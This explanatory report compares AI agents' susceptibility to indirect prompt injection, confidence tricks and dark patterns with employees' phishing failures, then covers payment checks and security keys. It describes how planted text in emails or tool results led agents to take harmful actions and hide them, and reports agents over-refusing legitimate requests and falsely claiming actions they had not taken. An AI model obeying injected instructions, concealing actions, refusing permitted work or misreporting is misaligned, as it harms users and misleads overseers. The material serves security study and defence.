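Gray Swan, a security company, tested agents in a three-week public competition sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI laboratories. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attack attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary job, such as checking a user's mail for anything urgent. The participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, and tried to use it to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In the mail scenario, that action was marking a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it. In other scenarios, the agent wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

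An attack usually had to pass two checks to count as a success. A program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action, and another language model judged whether the agent's final reply hid this from the user. Dziemian and colleagues calculate the success rate by dividing successes by all attempts, including those that participants never submitted for judging. The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 1.0% of attempts, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1.3%, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 4.8%.

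The same results give much higher failure rates when counted by scenario instead of by attempt. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 (35%), after about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 320 per scenario.

The reported rates are also lower because an attack counts as successful only if the agent conceals the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in its reply in about half of those cases. Opus 4.5 hid it in only 24% of the cases where it took the action, so it must have taken the action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. An agent that openly reports a harmful action has still failed, although its user has a chance to repair the damage.

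Other features of the competition made failure more likely than in ordinary use. Participants could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew exactly which action to target. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. That holds only if real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the participants. For every model, the number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in step with the number of attempts.

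General ability explained little of the difference in failure rates between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, yet one failed nearly twice as often as the other. Across all the models, the correlation between GPQA scores and failure rates was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more, although the more capable Claude models resisted attacks better than the less capable ones.

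### The figures developers publish

Developers report similar tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The reported rates vary so much from test to test that a single figure for a model means little. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from another Gray Swan test, which used attacks described as very strong. The table lists these results with those from the competition and Anthropic's browser figure, all for Opus 4.5.

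| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attempts allowed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Competition, counting attempts | 1 | 0.5% |
| Competition, counting scenarios | about 320 | 35% |
| Anthropic's browser test, with safeguards | 100 | 1.4% |
| Gray Swan's very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan's very strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan's very strong attacks | 100 | 63% |

The kind of work matters as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. When the agent was writing code, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When it operated a computer through the screen, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded. Within 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

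Two releases later, the coding result looked worse. VentureBeat reported that an automated attacker that adapted to Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards on. The model may have become easier to fool, or Anthropic may have made the test harder, but we can't tell which by comparing the system cards.

The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 compares several companies' models on the same test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results. With 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Claude Sonnet 5. The rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%.

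Anthropic published this comparison, in which its own models came out ahead. In OpenAI's tests, injections hidden in material from tools succeeded on 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against the Terra variant and 2.94% against the Luna variant, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Even the order of the models depends on who chose the attacks, since Sol was the weakest of the three in OpenAI's tests but the strongest GPT-5.6 model in Anthropic's comparison.

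When the attacks came directly from the user, Sol failed on only about 0.05% of them. An automated attacker wrote those attacks, and the two sets may have differed in strength, so the results don't show that text from tools is 75 times as dangerous. Still, a model that is very good at resisting attacks from its user can be noticeably worse at resisting attacks in text from tools. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship, describes the model as significantly more robust than Sol to jailbreaks. Jailbreaks come from users, so that claim may not apply to attacks in text from tools.

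Outside researchers have found comparable rates. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested an automated attacker against GPT-5 on 80 pairs of ordinary and malicious tasks. They report that the attacker succeeded about 5% of the time, and 30% of the time when it had four independent attempts. These figures can't both describe the same kind of attempt, because four attempts with a 5% chance each would give at most a 20% chance of success. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, failed 45.2% of the time.

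### Agents facing a confidence trick

All these tests plant instructions in material the agent reads. He et al. tested an attack closer to what employees face. Their agents managed a simulated user's payments, shopping, work and travel. The attacker, played by GPT-5.4, posed as someone the user might trust and kept up a conversation, asking for small sums first and larger ones later. The test had 160 tasks in Chinese and 160 in English.

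They scored each agent on five measures:

- D1 is the average amount of money the user lost per task.
- D2 is the share of the attacker's checkable claims that the agent actually checked.
- D3 is the point in the conversation at which the agent first recognised the attack and held to its refusal.
- D4 is the attack success rate, meaning the share of tasks in which the agent made an unauthorised payment or gave away credentials.
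- D5 counts the times the agent claimed to have done something it had not done.

They then reran every task with prompt injections added to the attacker's messages. These are the D4 results in Chinese, where each attacker had one conversation per task.

| Model | Deception alone | Deception with injections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |
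| Kimi-2.5 | 36.2% | 66.2% |
| Gemini-3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 58.1% | 70.6% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.6% | 76.9% |
| Seed-2.0 | 79.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% |

Adding injections nearly quadrupled GPT-5.4's failure rate but more than halved Opus 4.6's. Each rate is based on 160 tasks, so neither change is plausibly due to chance. He et al. suggest that Opus 4.6 detected the injections and then treated the whole conversation with more suspicion. They conclude that resisting deception and resisting injection are "orthogonal", or independent, abilities.

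The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that a model can be good at one of the two abilities and bad at the other, as these two models show. But models that did badly in one column mostly did badly in the other. By a rough calculation, the correlation between the columns is about 0.65, whereas independent abilities would give a correlation near zero. Some correlation is expected because the second condition includes all the deception of the first. Separating the two abilities would have required a third condition with injections but no confidence trick.

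On average, agents verified about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked, and the best agent, DeepSeek-v4, verified 31.6%. He and colleagues report that attacks became much more successful at the difficulty level where the agent could no longer reach anyone to ask, and they take this as proof that checking is the main defence. But at that level the attacker also gained detailed knowledge of the user's life, such as past payments and medical records. Since agents seldom checked claims even when they could, this knowledge may account for much of the increase.

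An agent could also achieve a low failure rate by refusing nearly everything. Given an extra safety instruction, GPT-5.4 fell for the deception in only 0.6% of tasks, or one in 160. But it also refused 55.0% of legitimate requests from real contacts in a separate set, and it had refused 45.0% even without the instruction. When injections were added, GPT-5.4 with the instruction still failed 45.0% of the time. Some apparent caution also consisted of false claims. Opus 4.6 claimed 195 times to have done things it had not done, and one such claim in the study was of having called the police.

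Results in one language didn't carry over to the other. GPT-5.4 failed on 18.1% of the deception tasks in Chinese and 43.1% in English, while Gemini-3.1 failed on 52.5% in Chinese and 38.8% in English. The English tasks also had different characters and customs, so the stories rather than the language may explain the difference.

Training against an attacker that learned from its failures cut the failure rate of Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, from 84.3% to 38.8% with deception alone and from 86.2% to 51.3% with injections.

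### Recognising an injection and obeying it anyway

A failure rate alone doesn't show why a model failed. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities: the model missed a relevant instruction, it saw the instructions but misjudged which took priority, or it reasoned correctly but still gave a response that broke the rule. More training on whose instructions take priority would address the second fault most directly and might do little for the third.

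Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, found evidence of the third fault in agents. They recorded the internal activity of eight open models just before each response, and fitted a simple statistical detector to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection. On kinds of work, attacks and standing instructions that the detector had not been fitted on, it ranked a turn with an injection above a turn without one between 93% and 98% of the time. On two of the models, the researchers also tested injections that an attacker had rewritten until the agent followed them, and the detector ranked those turns correctly more than 99% of the time. So a model's internal activity could clearly indicate an injection even when the model obeyed it.

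The researchers then read the reasoning that models had written out in 634 turns where the detector had found an injection. In the two most common kinds of failure, the model either never mentioned the danger in its reasoning or recognised it and then acted as if it had not. When a model reasoned its way to an effective defence, the attack failed 92.9% of the time.

Dong and colleagues call this a "knowledge–action gap", but "knowledge" may be too strong a word for what the detector picked up. They compared its scores with various descriptions of what the model might be registering. For two of the models, the best match was that a tool result contained a directive about how to respond. The description "prompt-injection risk is present" ranked from 3rd to 87th. A model can register that an email contains an instruction without registering that the instruction is illegitimate, and users want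 some instructions in emails followed.

Making the model attend to the sign helped, whatever the sign meant. When the detector fired, Dong and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a short warning about injections. On difficult tasks, this cut the failure rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 44.0% to 7.0% for GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Performance on ordinary tasks fell only slightly or not at all. These models could already have resisted most of the attacks that beat them, but their training had not made them do so reliably.

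### Have the rates fallen, and has any reached zero?

Only a comparison on the same test can show whether newer models resist better. Five are available.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Injection test in the Opus 5 card, 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |
| The same test, 15 attempts | GPT-5.5: 20.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
| Successful attacks from the competition, run again | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 45% | Gemini 3 Pro: 16% |
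| He and colleagues, deception with injections | GPT-5.4: 68.8% | GPT-6: 42.5% |
| He and colleagues, deception alone | GPT-5.4: 18.1% | GPT-6: 16.9% |

Three of the five comparisons show a large fall in the failure rate. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ only slightly, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 differ by two tasks out of 160 on deception alone. On this evidence, OpenAI's models have become better at resisting injections in one test but hardly any better at resisting deception alone.

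The Gemini comparison is slightly biased against the older model. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the competition, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had been a target and Gemini 3 Pro had not, so some of the attacks were chosen because they had worked against the older model. The researchers took at most nine attacks that had succeeded against each model in each scenario, so no more than 369 can have come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those worked again, the older model's failure rate on the remaining attacks would be about 36%, more than twice the newer model's rate.

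A fixed set of attacks can also make a new model seem more secure than it is if the model was trained on similar attacks. The organisers gave each laboratory the attacks that had worked on its own models, to help it improve them. Training on these attacks should help a model resist similar ones, but that improvement alone would not show how well the model would resist someone trying to find new ones.

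Several models have had a failure rate of zero in at least one test. GPT-5-Mini did so after its new training, and Qwen3.5-27B had a rate of 0.0% when Dong and colleagues added their warning, but in both cases the attacks had not been revised to overcome the new defence. Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts when writing code, but failed most of the time when it operated a computer through its screen and faced the same number of attempts.

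Opus 5 has the most impressive zero failure rate. No attack on it as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The test was probably demanding, because for Opus 4.8 Anthropic had professional attackers work on 129 web environments that it had kept out of the model's training. But 129 scenarios without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Opus 5 also failed 2.0% of the time in the broader test with 15 attempts, so its zero in the browser doesn't extend to everything an agent might read.

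## Which differences between employees and AI agents matter?

Comparing people's and agents' failure rates directly can mislead. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* puts people's 9% to 20% in phishing simulations next to a rate above 97% for email agents. But the 97% comes from standing instructions that researchers had tuned to make the agents fail, and employees don't work under instructions designed to make them fall for fraud. A fairer prediction has to start from how agents differ from employees, and some of the differences favour the agents.

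### Instructions and data in one stream

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the main technical reason to expect agents to do worse. He starts from an older attack on websites that query their databases with commands in a language called SQL. If a site builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor types in the name box, a visitor who types a piece of SQL instead may get the database to run it, and so read or change every record. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command, so that the database never runs the text.

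Unlike an employee, a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. It takes in one stream of text and uses all of it to predict the next token, which is roughly a word or part of a word. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, both the request and the hidden text affect the prediction. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to give priority to the recruiter. David C describes such measures as attempts to overlay the distinction on a technology that doesn't have it.

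David C suggests treating the model as a confused deputy, a computer security term for a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. An agent with access to its user's mailbox is such a deputy. A stranger can't open the mailbox, but can send it an email asking the agent to forward what is inside. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whether the person behind a request is entitled to what they want. David C thinks developers can reduce the risk with language models but not remove it, because the models are "inherently confusable".

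Like an AI agent, an accounts clerk can be tricked into misusing her access, as when a fraudster's email gets her to pay out money that he can't reach himself. Her manager's emails and the fraudster's arrive in the same inbox. Neither she nor the agent has a built-in way to separate instructions from data, as parameterised queries do for a database. But clerks hardly ever obey a stranger who tells them to disregard their manager, and models sometimes do. The lack of separation should therefore give agents a higher rate of precedence failures, in which an outsider's instructions override those of the person in charge, but it is no reason to expect agents to be worse at spotting a false invoice.

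Training affects how much higher the rate is. A learned distinction can still be a good one, as the detector built by Dong and colleagues and the browser results for Claude Opus 5 suggest. David C thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, but that is compatible with a very low failure rate.

### Knowing when to stop and ask

Schneier and Raghavan argue that instincts, habits and procedures protect a drive-through worker from being tricked. They let him judge a request by what he sees and hears, who is asking, and what is proper in his job. When something feels wrong, an "interruption reflex" makes him pause and reconsider, and he can tell the customer that he needs to ask his boss. In their view, a model reduces all this context to similarities between texts, tends to answer rather than admit doubt, and tends to please whoever is asking. They conclude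 that present models are "far more gullible than people".

The cash drawer example favours people because the customer gives a crude command with no story behind it. Schneier and Raghavan think that even a con artist dressed as a bank manager would have only a slim chance of success, but they offer no measurements. The evidence from phishing trials and payment fraud is less favourable. The Arup employee was suspicious of the first message, so he did have the reflex, but the fraudsters overcame it with a video call.

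Agents seem to check too seldom. In a test by He and colleagues, agents verified only about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked. But Schneier and Raghavan themselves say that models are overconfident and eager to please because of choices in training, and that they lack the reflex to check because of engineering. OpenAI has shown that training can supply this reflex for at least one attack. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the retrained browser agent caught an email that had previously made it send a resignation letter, and asked the user how to proceed. So this difference makes agents fail more often now, but it may not last.

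An agent that stops at a suspicious request also needs someone to ask about it. In a test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents received an email claiming that their owners' accounts had been compromised. Both identified it as social engineering and refused to comply, but they never seriously considered that the claim might be true, and they mostly reinforced each other's opinion in an online chat. They could verify identities only through the platforms that an attacker might have taken over. An employee in the same position could walk over to a colleague's desk and ask. Without an outside channel for checking such claims, an agent is more likely to believe a lie or ignore a genuine warning, though its owner could fix this by providing one.

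### Lessons that reach every copy

Agents' clearest advantage over employees is in training. Employees can skip a lesson or ignore it, but a developer trains an agent by changing the model itself, and every copy gets the change.

OpenAI trains its browser agent against an attacking model that revises its attempts, much as it trained GPT-5-Mini for *IH-Challenge*. According to The Decoder, the attacker gets a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions after each try, and the training focuses on the attacks that currently beat the agent. A developer can put an agent through thousands of attacks without it getting tired or closing the page, as an employee might.

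All this should lower the failure rate, and it seems to. Human attackers succeeded against GPT-5-Mini about a third as often after its training, while the San Diego pages reduced clicks only slightly. The tests were too different for a comparison of the two reductions to mean much, but OpenAI at least knew that its model had gone through the training.

Agents can learn to recognise a scam and still go along with it. 1Password, which sells a password manager and so has an interest in the results, built a test in which agents handle email, links and stored logins. Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* quotes the company's Jason Meller, who claims that every leading model can identify a phishing page when asked to. Yet one of the most capable models, when told to check an inbox, opened a phishing link, took the user's real password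 from the vault and typed it into the fake page within ten seconds. *AI agent phishing failures*, a second-hand summary by NHI Mgmt Group, reports that a short written lesson sharply improved the models' detection, but six of the eight still made critical mistakes. The Swiss employees who had fallen for all three emails despite already knowing everything on the training page had much the same problem.

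Identical copies of an agent help an attacker because they can all fail at once, and also because he can often get access to the same model and practise on it in private until something works. A fraudster can't practise this way on an employee. The adapted phishing emails in the experiment by Tan and colleagues give some idea of how much this practice helps. The researchers ruled out forged system messages and commands to ignore instructions, so the emails had to work by deception. In one, a supposed software architect approves of the recipient's progress, mentions a discussion they had on Thursday, and asks for an access token he needs before a switchover on Monday. The agent treated the email as genuine and complied.

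Tan and colleagues then tried their methods on nine agents they had not used to develop them. Four of the nine recognised fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45% of the malicious requests. An attack developed on one model may therefore work on another. The test had no human participants, so we don't know how many employees would have fallen for the same emails.

### The same tricks on people and agents

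Two studies have tested people and agents on the same deceptions, using dark patterns rather than phishing. Dark patterns are website features that steer visitors into something they didn't want, such as a pre-ticked box for expensive shipping. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, gave 200 people and six agents tasks such as buying flowers, on 600 websites generated for the study and on stored copies of real ones. Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *SusBench*, tested 29 people and five agents on 55 live consumer websites, using a browser extension that inserted dark patterns as each page loaded. Neither team warned its human participants, and 25 of the 29 in the second study thought the tricks were part of the original websites.

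| Share of tasks in which the trick worked | People | GPT-5 | All agents tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues, generated websites | 31.0% | 70.8% | 59.6–78.5% |
| Cuvin and colleagues, copies of real websites | 33.4% | 69.9% | 55.0–71.4% |
| Guo, Wolfe and colleagues | 32.5% | 31.7% | 31.7–37.6% |

People did about equally well in both studies, but GPT-5 failed more than twice as often in one as in the other. This may be partly because the two teams ran it with different agent software. The studies also used different mixes of tricks. Cuvin and colleagues included a category that the other study lacked, obstruction, such as making prices hard to compare. Obstruction worked on GPT-5 95.9% of the time and on people 44.0% of the time.

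The mix can't explain everything, because false signs of popularity, such as invented reviews, worked on GPT-5 in 88.6% of tasks in the first study and in under 7% in the second. The first team could also make a trick harder after watching an agent attempt it, but they ran only one round of this, and the gap was nearly as wide on the copies of real websites, so it probably wasn't the main cause. The same model can look twice as gullible as people or no more gullible, depending on who builds the test.

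Guo, Wolfe and colleagues detected no overall difference between people and agents (p = 0.18). With only about 300 human attempts, they could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points.

In one study, people and agents were vulnerable to the same tricks. Hidden information deceived both most of the time, while attempts to shame them into a choice rarely worked on either. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports a similar overlap but gives different causes for people and agents. People relied on habit and rules of thumb, while agents pursued the task so narrowly that they neglected to protect the user. When agents avoided a trick, it was often by accident, because the shortest path to their goal happened to bypass it.

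*When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) claims that web agents have structural flaws rather than psychological weaknesses. That may be the right explanation for why agents are deceived, but tricks that work on people can still work on agents. In *DECEPTICON*, false urgency worked on agents between 50.0% and 87.5% of the time, compared with 22.7% for people.

These studies are only indirect evidence about employees and email. Cuvin and colleagues distinguish dark patterns from phishing, neither team gave its participants security training, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) rejects borrowing a human failure rate from another study because the websites and scenarios differ. It calls instead for testing a representative group of people in a way that doesn't put them on their guard.

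No published study appears to have sent the same phishing emails to trained employees and to AI agents. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) comes fairly close. In its experiment on 101 people, 54% clicked on emails that a model had written without human help, compared with 12% for a control email. The researchers also tested how well models detect an email's intent, but a model that detects a scam may still carry it out, as 1Password's agent did.

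For *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) wrote matched pairs of harmless and phishing emails for an invented company. They gave people a brief training module and asked them to sort the emails, then tested software classifiers on the same emails. Nobody had to act on an email, and the study didn't test AI agents. The researchers have released the emails, so another team could test agents on them.

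### Does intelligence help?

OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human agent. *DECEPTICON* reports results that seem to conflict with this. As one family of models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the share of tasks in which the trick worked rose from 38.5% to 73.7%. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer raised that share from 37.6% to 71.2%. In one task, Gemini had to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged it to secure a particular one before it was gone forever. When Gemini could reason only briefly, it dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and bought a different air fryer. When it could reason for longer, it closed the pop-up, but later recalled it as a possible sign of a worthwhile product and bought the advertised one.

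Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, but their figures suggest that weaker agents often fail before the trick can work, for example by never reaching the checkout where they could buy the wrong shipping. The smallest model completed only 11.7% of its tasks, and in at least about half of its attempts it neither completed the task nor fell for the trick. The same is true of at least 46% of Gemini's attempts with the least reasoning. OpenAI's o3 failed about equally often regardless of how much it reasoned.

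More recent evidence fits OpenAI's prediction better. Newer models have mostly resisted prompt injection better than older ones on the same tests, although GPT-6 did only slightly better than GPT-5.4 against deception alone. Even if the prediction is right, people fail so often that a model could easily do better than a human agent without being immune.

### Does the comparison excuse a fault?

The Decoder objects to OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to online scams on two grounds. First, scams exploit inattention, trust and time pressure in people, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in how language models work. Second, people can be trained to resist scams, but OpenAI is responsible for repairing its own product. The article argues that by making the comparison, OpenAI either shifts the burden to its users or suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams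 because humans do.

The point about causes is right for an email that tells the agent to ignore its user, but not for a false claim that the department head has approved a refund. An agent that perfectly separated instructions from data would still have to decide whether to believe the claim. Training has also helped employees little and some models a good deal, which is the opposite of the supposed contrast in training.

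The complaint about responsibility is stronger, because OpenAI builds the agent, chooses how to train it and decides when to release it, whereas an employer doesn't design its clerks. OpenAI also asks users to take precautions, such as checking confirmation requests carefully and avoiding broad instructions. The complaint would be fair if OpenAI used employees' failures to justify releasing an agent it could have made safer.

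But an employer that knows some staff will be deceived has more reason to stop any one of them from sending HK$200 million based on a video call. OpenAI drew the same lesson from its customer-service example. David C, who regards the flaw as technical, as The Decoder does, gives similar advice without mentioning employees. He warns that a language model may be the wrong tool wherever an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

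### How the two conclusions fare

None of these differences changes the modest conclusion, because it is about people. Direct training and freedom from tiredness should make agents fail less often, but they aren't enough to exempt agents from that conclusion. Neither lets an agent tell a forged approval from an identical real one, and no test has shown that they make agents immune.

The strong conclusion is more vulnerable to these differences. If employees keep clicking on phishing links because they are busy, act from habit and skip the lesson, their failure rate is poor evidence about a model that takes every lesson. Agents also lack a boundary between instructions and data, and attackers can practise on the same model they will attack. Both differences make a lasting failure rate more likely, but they would do so however employees behaved, so they don't support the inference from employees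 to agents. The human evidence that does apply to agents is about the work itself, since clerks and agents must both sometimes act on claims they can't check.

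## How do organisations limit the damage, and does that carry over to AI agents?

A clerk will sometimes believe a false email, but her employer can arrange things so that this mistake alone doesn't lose money. Companies have several ways to do this, and the best ones work even when she suspects nothing.

### Checks on a payment

Suppose the clerk again receives an email in the finance director's name, asking for an urgent wire transfer. Her company could require a call-back, where she telephones the director on a number the company already has before paying. This stops an impostor, even one who has broken into the director's real email account, because he doesn't control the director's phone. Calling a supplier in the same way stops an impostor who sends new bank details. A call-back doesn't stop a genuine contractor who bills for hours he never worked, because he will confirm his own invoice.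 Call-backs also delay payments and interrupt directors.

The clerk has to call even when nothing seems wrong, because a check she makes only when suspicious depends on her spotting the lie. She must also call through a channel the fraudster didn't supply, unlike the Arup employee, who was reassured by a video meeting the fraudster had set up.

A bank's call-back helped a city government in Oregon in April 2025, after it had wired over $6 million to a fraudster. According to the FBI, the receiving account had appeared in another victim's complaint the month before, so the receiving bank, which had no stake in the story the city's staff had believed, asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions. They proved to be fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the money.

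A company can also require a second employee to approve large payments. This helps most against deadlines and demands for secrecy, because the fraudster now has to convince someone he may not have prepared for. If each of two employees would wrongly approve one fraudulent payment in ten, and their mistakes were independent, only one in a hundred would get through. But their mistakes won't be independent if both rely on the same convincing email, and a second approver who assumes the first has checked everything adds no protection. Requiring a second approval also takes up another employee's time and delays payments when that person is away.

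A spending limit requires no judgement and caps the loss from every kind of deception, including the contractor's false hours. But it lets small frauds through and slows large genuine payments. It should apply to the total as well as to each payment. The Arup employee's 15 transfers averaged about HK$13 million, so a limit of HK$15 million per transfer might have changed little. The same limit on a week's total would have prevented most of the loss.

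### Logins that a false site can't use

Many phishing messages are designed to steal passwords. Companies often add another step to the login, such as a code from the employee's phone, but an employee can type a code into a fake site as easily as a password. Cloudflare (2022), an internet infrastructure company, described an attack designed to exploit this. In July 2022, at least 76 of its employees received text messages in under a minute. The messages linked to a copy of the company's login page, at an address registered less than 40 minutes earlier. The page immediately sent the attacker anything typed into it, so that the attacker could use a code before it expired.

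Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords on a fake site. The attacker tried the passwords on the real site and failed, because Cloudflare's staff must also use a hardware security key, a small device that answers a challenge from the website. The key's answer is tied to the address of the site that issued the challenge, so an answer made for the fake site doesn't work on the real one. Employees can't read the answer out over the phone either, so even one who is completely fooled can't give an attacker everything needed to log in.

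That was a single attack, and Cloudflare sells some of the products it credits with stopping it. Google's *New research* (2019) reports broader evidence from a year-long study of attempts to hijack accounts. Codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones, while prompts on the user's phone stopped 99% and 90%. Nobody who used only security keys fell victim to targeted phishing, but the summary doesn't give the number of these users, and people who choose to use keys may be unusually careful.

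Google's own staff are a better test because they were required to use security keys. According to Engadget's *Mandatory keys cut successful phishing attacks on Google to zero* (2018), the company, which had more than 85,000 employees, had no reported or confirmed account takeovers after it began requiring keys in 2017. There was no control group, and CyberScoop quotes researchers who studied a two-year rollout at Google as saying the benefit "can only be measured in terms of what did not happen". Still, a known mechanism explains why these attacks fail, so the record is more convincing than a series of phishing tests in which nobody happened to click.

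Weaker methods can look almost as good when all attacks are averaged together. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) claims that multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. Most of those attacks may be crude and automated. Google's text-message codes stopped all automated attempts, but about a quarter of targeted attacks got through.

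Secure logins also have to suit everyone who works for the organisation. *Phishing-Resistant Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) Success Story*, by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that seasonal workers at the Department of Agriculture couldn't get the standard government identity card, and that the cards didn't survive decontamination in some laboratories. The department adopted FIDO, the standard that Cloudflare's keys use. CISA's *USDA Stops Credential Phishing with FIDO Authentication* notes that attackers can't get into an account protected this way even if staff go along with a phishing attempt.

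Users also don't always have their devices with them. In one of Google's experiments, 38% didn't have their phone when asked to confirm a login. And a secure login doesn't stop a properly logged-in employee from making a payment by mistake, as happened at Arup, where the fraudsters didn't need anyone's password.

### Warnings and early alarms

Companies also put warnings on suspicious emails. The first ETH trial tested these alongside its training page. Lain and colleagues counted 2,994 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, among employees who saw no warnings. Employees who saw a short warning took 998, and those whose warning also gave reasons, such as a link whose text didn't match its destination, took 893. Giving reasons made no significant difference, but warnings of either kind prevented about two thirds of the failures, whereas training seemed to do harm.

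*Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions* (Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono, 2025) compared 11 measures at a German university hospital. Staff received a fake email about a voucher from the hospital cafeteria. Each version went to 587 people, and 16.5% of those who got the plain version tried to log in on the fake page.

| Measure | Reduction in attempted logins |
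|---|---|
| "External" tag in the subject line | 17% (not significant) |
| Sender's display name removed | 18% (not significant) |
| "External" tag in the sender field | 24% (not significant) |
| Warning page after the click | 44% |
| "External" tag as a banner in the email | 53% |
| All three "external" tags together | 58% |
| Links disabled | 61% |
| Phishing warning banners (three designs) | 80–94% |
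| Delivery to the spam folder | 90% |

The "external" tags bear directly on whether knowing a message's source protects people, because the source is all they reveal. The voucher supposedly came from the hospital's own cafeteria, so a tag marking the email as external was a real clue. A tag in the subject line or sender field had no clear effect, though with groups of this size the study could easily have missed a one-fifth reduction in failures. A banner roughly halved failures overall, but the effect wasn't significant among medical staff or among administrative and IT staff, with only about 100 people in each of those groups.

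The phishing warnings did much better, but something has to detect the phishing first. In both studies, the organisers knew which emails were fake and put the warnings on those. A real filter would miss some well-made lures and flag some genuine emails, and staff who kept seeing false alarms might start ignoring the warnings. Tolsdorf and colleagues did not track false alarms and regard their results as a likely upper bound on the warnings' effectiveness.

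Employees who spot a fake email can protect those who don't. Lain and colleagues gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails, and over 15 months they reported about 9% of the fakes, with no sign of tiring. Around 10% of these reports arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if 100 employees received the same email, between 8 and 25 would report it, with one report very likely within five minutes. That is optimistic if only eight people report it, because the chance of a report within five minutes is then about 57%, rising to about 94% within half an hour.

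Half an hour is fast enough to be useful. In an earlier simulation at the German hospital, about 6.5% of staff tried to log in during the first 12 hours, and 26% had tried by the end. Removing the email on the first day could have prevented most of these attempts.

Someone has to sort the reports. In the ETH trial, 68% were accurate, while at Cloudflare more than 90% turn out not to be threats, though the company still encourages employees to report. During the 2022 attack, the first reports came in about a minute after the messages went out, and within another two minutes the security team had confirmed that company devices couldn't reach the fake site. Cloudflare didn't reprimand the three employees who entered their passwords, because it wants people to report their own mistakes. In the ETH trial, only 6% of those who took a dangerous action reported the email immediately.

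### Getting the money back

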